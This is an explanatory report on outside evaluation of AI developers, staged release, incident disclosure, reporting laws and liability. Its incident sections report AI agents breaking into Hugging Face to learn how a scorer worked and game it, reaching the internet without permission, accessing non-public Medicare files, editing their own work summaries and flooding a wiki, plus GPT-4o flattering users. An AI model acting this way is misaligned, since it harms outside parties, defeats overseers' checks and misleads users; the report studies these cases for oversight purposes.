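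A separate METR study of Anthropic shows that deep access can help outsiders reach specific conclusions, but that the public may see little of the evidence. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had considered most useful for its conclusions. METR acknowledged that readers therefore have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

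The conclusion was awkward for a company whose chief executive was calling for a slower pace, which is some evidence that METR doesn't simply approve what it is shown. It is less clear what should follow from the conclusion. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* recounts that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood. Even when an outside evaluator publicly contradicts a developer, the developer still decides whether to act.

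### Voluntary commitments and state laws

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to stronger internal controls and outside safety assessments in place of new federal rules, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). The Associated Press reported that the accord also provides for a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court, so a company that fails an assessment faces embarrassment, and perhaps political pressure, but no legal penalty for the failure itself.

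The accord has already had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its four assessments support its commitments under the accord. But the company chose the evaluators and negotiated a different scope with each, so the accord has not produced a common standard for comparing OpenAI's result with a competitor's. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027.

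State law could require outside checks. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. OpenAI planned to follow GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.1 within about a month, and at that pace an auditor who examined one model a year would miss most releases. A yearly audit is better suited to examining how a company decides on releases, since its findings could apply to every model.

California legislators drafted two measures in 2025 to oversee AI auditors. SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and an early version offered certified developers some protection in lawsuits. That protection would give companies a strong reason to seek a certificate, but also to prefer whichever body granted one most easily. To guard against this, the state could withdraw its approval from a lax certifier. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and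 created a way to report misconduct. A register can't show how strict an auditor is, but a record of complaints and past audits would give the public more to judge by than the auditor's name alone.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but doesn't define the term, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026). They warn that limits on access, information and time make evaluations less rigorous, and they propose a common vocabulary for describing levels of access. Without one, a company that gives evaluators six weeks with selected models and a company that gives them an employee's laptop can both claim to have met the requirement.

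InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had suggested companies should prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set threshold of capability. They left open how anyone would enforce this. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next words of a text. The perplexity values OpenAI publishes come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, and its chief scientist accepts that such values are hard to compare between laboratories. Amodei had presented proposals for legislation a few hours before OpenAI's proposal.

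### What certification labels do to trust

Most people will never read an audit report, but they might see a label on a product. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about hypothetical uses of AI with and without a label. The label increased trust and willingness to use the system, and its effect was larger when the stakes were high. Interviewees thought a label could ease worries about privacy and data protection more readily than worries about how well a system performs.

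Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) got a weaker result in *In Seal We Trust?*. Seals did not generally change participants' trust in an AI system, but they raised it among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. The seals participants most wanted, those that verify a system's properties, were also the ones they understood least.

Neither experiment shows that labels improve calibration. The systems in the survey were imaginary, so the labels did not reflect actual performance, and people who trusted the issuer had not seen how strictly it worked. Both results would be expected if a label raised trust in any system that carried it. To find out whether a label helps people tell good systems from bad ones, researchers would have to give some participants a good system and others a bad one, label the systems at the rates a real certifier would, and measure whether reliance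 on the bad system fell.

Older evidence from websites shows that outside certification can mislead people. *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications and search results* (Edelman, 2011) compared sites that carried a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, with sites that didn't. The certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. TRUSTe did little to verify applicants, and dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal. Visitors who trusted sites more because of the seal were worse calibrated than those who ignored it.

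### Cost, secrecy, capture and false assurance

Strict audits require skilled people and delay some good products. Suppose developers plan 100 releases, of which 5 are unsound. Each of the two imaginary auditors would wrongly stop about 5 of the 95 sound ones. The strict auditor would also stop 4 or 5 of the unsound ones, and the lenient auditor only 1. The strict auditor therefore raises no more false alarms than the lenient one, though about half of the releases it stops would be sound. Companies also fear falling behind rivals that take fewer precautions. OpenAI argues that common standards would reduce this disadvantage, which is a good argument for rules that bind every developer.

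The direct expense of outside checks looks modest. In six months, METR raised commitments of about $71 million to fund all of its work, or about 31 cents for each of the 230 million people who ask ChatGPT about health in a week.

Developers have a real reason to withhold some evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that McCandlish accepted that Anthropic's redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what was speeding up Anthropic's research were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. However, a developer could give the same reason for withholding embarrassing facts.

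An evaluator who has seen the full text can partly solve the problem of redactions. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it judged the redactions by their scope, the reasons given for them, how they balanced the company's interests against society's, and whether they mattered to the conclusions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, METR could state that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it said so. Readers still have to trust METR, but on a narrower question.

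**Capture.** An auditor that depends on the company it audits may go easy on it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the evaluators' teams and choose which staff they meet. METR is funded by donations and charges no fee for its evaluations, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that AI companies give it access and free use of their models. An evaluator that lost this access could do much less of its work, so refusing fees removes only part of the pressure to go easy on the companies.

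A field experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more accurate. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then cut their pollution. None of the three changes depends on what is being audited, although language models are harder to evaluate than smoke is to measure, and a state has few qualified evaluators of frontier models to assign. AI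 companies have adopted none of the changes in full.

**False assurance.** An audit can do harm if people hear "independently assessed" and stop checking. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier AI company, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners work in teams and have state authority. During the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, outside researchers had six days on site and had AI agents do much of the analysis, which the researchers described as often wrong or overconfident.

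In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) cite research showing that AI audits seldom bring accountability, partly because auditors examine a model's outputs and ignore the organisation around it. They propose examining both throughout development, and call this "assurance", a term borrowed from accounting. They have tried their method on a document-tagging tool and a tool for allocating housing aid, and interviewed six experts about it. The results are early evidence that the method is usable, but they don't show whether it catches unsound systems.

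The reply to Krell is that a small team can still find serious faults, and without one the public would have only the company's account. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomes the arrangement as the kind of openness people have wanted from AI companies, and argues that good oversight also protects a company's business. The danger is that readers will take a narrow pass as a general one. Apollo has agreed to list the questions it could not assess and to explain how redactions affect its conclusions. If newspapers and product pages repeated that list along with the verdict, readers would be more likely to place 58% confidence in a pass, as it deserves, rather than 90%.

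## Monitoring, disclosure and withdrawal after release

Outside evaluators usually have access to a model for a few weeks, while its users may depend on it for a year or more. Users give the model a large number of real tasks under real conditions, which tests before release lack. This use becomes evidence of reliability only if somebody counts the tasks, finds the ones that went wrong and is prepared to withdraw the system if there are too many failures.

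### A release in stages

Suppose the developer of the drug chatbot wants fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its answers to be dangerously wrong. It could open the chatbot to everyone and wait for complaints, or it could release the chatbot in stages:

1. A limited group uses the chatbot until it has given 5,000 answers.
2. Pharmacists check all 5,000 and record the dangerous ones.
3. The developer estimates the failure rate from the count.
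4. It compares the count with limits that it wrote down before the stage began, then widens the release, keeps it at the same size or withdraws the chatbot.

A chatbot with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would give about 5 dangerous answers per stage. If the pharmacists find none or one, the 95% upper bound on the rate is below 1 in 1,000, and the developer can widen the release. If they find 10 or more, the chatbot is very probably worse than the standard, and the developer should withdraw it. With 2 to 9, the developer doesn't yet know enough and should go on checking. The chance of each outcome depends on the true rate:

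| True rate of dangerous answers | Widen | Keep checking | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 74% | 26% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 93% | 3% |
| 3 in 1,000 | almost 0% | 7% | 93% |

Releasing a system in stages also limits the harm. If 3 in 1,000 answers are dangerous, about 15 people would receive one during the limited stage, compared with 3,000 a day after a full release with a million daily uses.

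The developer has to set the limits in advance because it will be tempted to try again after a bad result. With up to five attempts, a chatbot whose true rate is 1 in 1,000 would be cleared 19% of the time instead of 4%.

Developers already do some monitoring after release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, lists such monitoring and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments.

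### What breaks the loop

Pharmacists can't check every answer once a chatbot has many users, so developers rely on complaints and automated monitors, both of which miss some failures. Suppose users report only a tenth of the dangerous answers. A chatbot that gives 3 dangerous answers per 1,000 would then produce an average of 1.5 reports per stage, and the developer would widen its release 56% of the time.

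A developer can estimate how many failures it is missing by comparing two ways of finding them. If users report 40 dangerous answers, a monitor finds 50, and 10 are on both lists, the monitor caught a quarter of the failures that users reported. Its 50 are therefore probably about a quarter of all failures, which puts the total near 200, with about 120 on neither list. This assumes the two methods find failures independently. If both catch the obvious failures and miss the subtle ones, the true total is higher.

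A count of failures also means little without the number of uses. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI spotted 27 instances of models editing the summaries they used to continue their work. That would be an alarming rate over 10,000 runs but a very low one over 10 billion.

Updates restart the count, often before it is large enough to be useful. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in just under a year, or about one every ten weeks. A hospital tool that writes 40 drafts a day would need 125 days to complete a stage of 5,000. Failure rates can also change without a new model. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than it changed at the switch to the next. Some of that variation may come from changes to the system prompt, the standing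 instructions a developer gives a model.

The first people to use a system in a staged release bear a risk for everyone who comes later. A hospital can test a sepsis alert without showing the alerts to clinicians, but developers can't learn how a chatbot deals with people unless people use it. Developers can ask for volunteers, though volunteers probably know more about AI than later users and may get better results. Staged release also works badly when a single failure could do enormous harm, because that failure may happen in the first stage.

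### A six-part standard for deployment

Konrad and colleagues propose a way to judge whether the arrangements around a system are good enough for a particular use. Their standard, Verification Coverage, has six parts, and each answers a different way in which a deployment can go wrong. An invented hospital that uses a language model to draft medicine instructions for patients going home might score as follows:

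| Part | What it requires | The hospital | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined domain | Real use stays within a declared scope | The tool is for adults on general wards, who account for 97% of its drafts | 1 |
| Independent checkability | Somebody can check the outputs without relying on the model | A pharmacist compares each draft with the prescription | 1 |
| Monitoring | A statistically valid plan to detect failures and drift | A second pharmacist rechecks 200 random drafts a month | 1 |
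| Accountability | A named person or body is responsible | The chief pharmacist | 1 |
| Contestability | Affected people can get reasons and appeal | Patients can ring a helpline, which publishes its response times and results | 1 |
| Revocation | Triggers, a decision-maker and a procedure for withdrawal, all fixed in advance | None | 0 |

The overall result is the lowest of the six scores:

VC = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆)

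The hospital averages 0.83, but its result is 0, so it should not use the tool yet. The result is the lowest score because strength elsewhere can't make up for the weakest part. If the second pharmacist found that dangerous errors had tripled, she could report it, but nobody would have agreed how many errors should stop the tool or who could stop it. The wards might go on using it while managers argued. The hospital could fix this by requiring the chief pharmacist to suspend the tool within four hours if a monthly sample contains more than two dangerous errors. Staff would also need to remain able to write the instructions themselves.

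A pass under the standard allows an institution to consider a deployment but doesn't require it to go ahead. Konrad and colleagues also want the six scores shown alongside any average, so readers can see which part is missing.

The yes-or-no scores are crude. The hospital gets full marks for monitoring, but if 1 in 200 drafts were dangerous, its monthly sample would include no dangerous drafts 37% of the time. Konrad and colleagues suggest measures for each part, such as the share of queries inside the declared scope, but they don't say how high that share must be to score a 1.

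The rule may also be too strict. Konrad and colleagues rate existing American and European arrangements as high, medium or low on each part, in medicine, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice. Every field has at least one low rating, such as monitoring in medicine and revocation in employment. If a low rating counted as a zero, the rule would withhold authorisation in all five fields, even for systems that do better than the people they assist. The ratings are more useful for identifying what each field should fix next.

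The standard is a proposal. Konrad and colleagues call it "not a validated universal scalar score" and present their ratings as an illustration rather than a measurement. Nobody has yet tested whether deployments that meet all six conditions do less harm.

### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday the problem was clear. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

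Before release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the company had no release test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI trusted the users and released the update. It thinks the problem may have come partly from training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Flattering answers often earn a thumbs-up, so both the training and the user trial counted some failures as successes, and collecting the same kind of rating from more users would not have corrected this.

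OpenAI did not announce the change in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It announced the withdrawal within days in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and published a longer explanation on 2 May. It promised to test for flattery before release, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics are good, to try some models with volunteers first, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

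### The Hugging Face breach, July 2026

AI agents taking part in one of OpenAI's internal tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Monitoring has to start before a model is released, because tests can harm outsiders too.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team noticed in May that agents sometimes reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and on-call staff decided the test could continue.

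The main part of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped it, and the company disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Forlini (2026) gives the later dates in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to look at its own systems. It found evidence on 20 July that its agents were the attackers and said so publicly on 21 July.

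OpenAI shut down the research prototype, isolated its tests more strictly and began to monitor agents' reasoning and actions more closely. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and other states asked it to keep its documents.

In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had broken in to obtain the test's solutions. METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had asked to investigate, corrected this on 26 August. They reported that the agents could already produce answers and had broken in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept those answers as genuine. A prompt admission is valuable, but readers should treat the accompanying explanation as provisional until somebody else has seen the evidence.

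### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public files on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Neither OpenAI nor the government noticed at the time. OpenAI found the episode while reviewing billions of past training and test runs after the Hugging Face breach, and had documented it by 12 August.

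Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. On 10 September OpenAI emailed a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, saw the email about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the website offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident on 19 September, and the public heard later in the month.

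The government found out 83 days after the event. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record what its agent had done, then knew for at least 29 days without telling the agency. A legal deadline for reports would have shortened only the second period.

OpenAI found no sign that its agent had reached patients' records, and ministers called the impact minor. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, still complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government.

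Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that Australia plans to make AI companies report breaches and to create a regulator that can evaluate models and impose penalties. All the recommendations of a rapid review were accepted in November, and the government intends to introduce the bill in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report, and acknowledged that reporting was still voluntary. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* adds that the government has ordered a check of its own systems by March for weaknesses that AI agents could exploit.

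### Who decides which failures become public

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing cases in which its models act against its intentions, along with reports on six such cases. Any employee can flag a case, and senior safety and alignment staff decide whether to investigate it. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that no industry-wide standard exists, and that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months late.

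The six reports did not include the Medicare incident, which OpenAI had documented a month earlier. Waiting was reasonable because Services Australia had confirmed the flaw only on 15 September and was still working out how to repair the website. But a member of the public who read all six reports could not have known the incident was missing, although OpenAI warned that the list was incomplete and did not show how often such failures occur, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*.

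Other cases became public only because outsiders found them. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026)). OpenAI had known about the episode but had not disclosed it because the company did not consider it a security incident.

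Failures found by outsiders can help people interpret a developer's own reports. Suppose developer A has 10 serious failures in a year and publishes 9, while developer B has 40 and publishes 4. Anyone who only counts the published reports will trust B more. Now suppose outsiders independently find 10 failures at each company, of which A had already published 9 and B only 1. A then appears to publish about 90% of its failures and B about 10%, so the best estimates are 10 failures for A and 40 for B. Without such an outside search, a developer that looks hard for failures and admits them will seem less reliable than one that doesn't look.

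### What admitting a failure does to trust

Hardly any research measures how the public responds when an AI company admits a failure. Experiments on related questions suggest that an admission can lower trust in a product and raise trust in the people responsible for it. In *Transparent Communication about Negative Features of COVID-19 Vaccines Decreases Acceptance but Increases Trust* (2021), Petersen, Bor and colleagues gave Danes and Americans different descriptions of a vaccine. Descriptions that disclosed the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered that trust and did not make people more willing to take the vaccine.

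Calibration roughly requires people to expect less of a product when they learn of a fault, and to give more credence to the maker's other statements if the maker volunteered the news. In the vaccine experiments, however, people learned of drawbacks in advance, whereas an AI company usually has to explain something that has already gone wrong.

People also respond well to candour about medical mistakes. Mazor and colleagues (2004), in *Health Plan Members' Views about Disclosure of Medical Errors*, asked people to imagine that a doctor had made an error in their care. They trusted the doctor more and were less likely to say they would change doctors when the doctor fully admitted the error. Patients who had actually been harmed might react differently.

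The type of failure also affects how well an apology repairs trust. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues showed people a job applicant accused of filing an incorrect tax return in an earlier job. An apology repaired trust better than a denial when the error seemed to come from ignorance of the rules, but a denial worked better when the error seemed deliberate. This gives a company a bad incentive, because people may forgive it for admitting that it misunderstood a warning but punish it for admitting that it ignored one.

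Repairing trust can also make it less accurate. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) had people look for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with the help of an automated aid. After seeing it make mistakes, people distrusted the aid even when it was more reliable than they were. Explaining why it might err restored their trust and made them rely on it more, even when this was unwarranted, but did not help them judge how often it erred.

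After a failure, a developer that wants trust to follow reliability should publish not only an apology and the cause but also how many times the failure occurred, in how many uses, whether the repair has reduced the rate, and which tasks the failure still affects. Researchers could test whether such a notice improves calibration by giving it to users of two systems, one that the developer has repaired and one that it hasn't, and measuring whether reliance recovers only on the repaired system.

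### Legal duties to monitor and report

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The duty has applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

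The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and education, to monitor those systems after sale. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other safety laws. So for now, the Act gives the Commission more power over the companies that make the underlying models than over many of the systems used to decide who gets a job or a loan.

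New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The largest developers of frontier models will have to publish their safety procedures and report safety incidents to the state. California has had a similar law since the start of 2026. The deadlines differ considerably:

| Rule | Deadline for a report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | Enforceable since August 2026 |
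| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | From January 2027 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force |
| US medical-device rules | 30 days for most reports by manufacturers, 5 working days for urgent ones | In force |
| Australia's planned law | Not yet fixed | Bill due in 2027 |

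Under a 72-hour rule, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare incident by about 15 August instead of 10 September, if the rule covered it. The American state laws might not have covered it, because they focus on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and the agent hurt nobody. Even if they had, OpenAI would have reported to a state office, not to Services Australia. All these deadlines also start when a company learns of an incident, so a company that monitors badly has less to report. Reporting rules therefore need to require companies to monitor for incidents as well.

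Medical-device law shows the uses and limits of monitoring after release. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries. The FDA publishes many of these reports but warns that they can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because some problems go unreported and nobody knows how often each device is used. The agency can order a follow-up study for some devices, though few AI devices have a published one. Manufacturers can also submit a plan that describes future updates and how they will be tested. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application, and the plan provides for new evidence with each version.

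### What carries over from aviation

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misread the same instructions and narrowly missed the ground. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed. Partly as a result, the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976.

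Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send NASA confidential reports of mistakes and near misses. NASA, which has no power to punish anyone, removes names before it shares the lessons. A person who reports within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator for an unintentional violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and airlines must separately report accidents and certain serious incidents to investigators.

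AI developers and regulators could copy most of this. A neutral body could collect reports of near misses from every company, such as when OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet in May, and warn the other companies before one of them had a breach. Protecting those who report promptly would weaken the incentive to stay quiet. Australia may adopt a version of this protection. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that companies can expect some protection from penalties if they report in time.

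Other parts of the aviation model transfer less well to AI. Aviation accident rates can be calculated because airlines record flights and hours, but AI companies seldom publish how often people use a system for a given task. Aircraft types also change slowly, so lessons from accidents stay relevant for years. A pilot who makes a mistake usually notices it and has her own life at stake, while a chatbot's user may never learn that its advice was wrong. One advantage AI developers have over airlines is that they can search stored records for a failure long after it happened, as OpenAI did when it found the Medicare incident. They can do this only if they have kept the records and users' privacy allows the search.

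### Liability and insurance

If a company has to pay for the harm its AI system causes, it has a reason to monitor the system even when no regulator is watching. Courts have begun to apply ordinary law to chatbots. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website misinformed him about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told him.

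Opacity makes some claims difficult to prove, since an injured person may be unable to show what went wrong inside a model. The European Union's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They also allow a court to presume that a product was defective when its technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The developer then has to show that the product wasn't defective, and good monitoring records would help.

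Liability gives developers only a weak incentive to prevent faults when few victims claim. Suppose a fault does $1,000 of harm to each of 100,000 people, $100 million in all, and the developer could have prevented it for $10 million. If only 2% of the victims sue and win, the developer pays $2 million in damages, so it saves money by leaving the fault alone. Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability also fails when the harm is larger than the company can pay, and that regulation is more useful in such cases.

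Fear of lawsuits can discourage disclosure, because an admission gives claimants evidence. Experience in one American hospital system suggests that this fear may be exaggerated. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) found that lawsuits against the University of Michigan Health System fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient visits after it began to tell patients about medical errors and offer compensation where it was at fault. Claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan during part of that time, so the programme may not explain the whole drop. The hospitals also offered money with their admissions, which AI companies rarely do.

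An insurer that covers AI failures has reason to ask for test results, usage figures and a withdrawal plan, and to charge more when they are poor, so premiums could reflect how reliable a system is. But insurers depend on losses that don't happen all at once. If 1,000 hospitals each have an independent 1% chance of a claim in a year, their insurer can expect about 10 claims and will rarely see more than 20. If all 1,000 use the same model, and there is a 1% chance that an update makes it dangerous everywhere, the insurer will usually pay nothing but occasionally face 1,000 claims together. The average number of claims is the same, but the shared failure could bankrupt the insurer. In late 2025 several American insurers sought permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Insurers could limit the danger by capping how much cover they sell for any one model, or by requiring hospitals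 to install updates at different times, so that a few would discover a fault before the rest installed the update.
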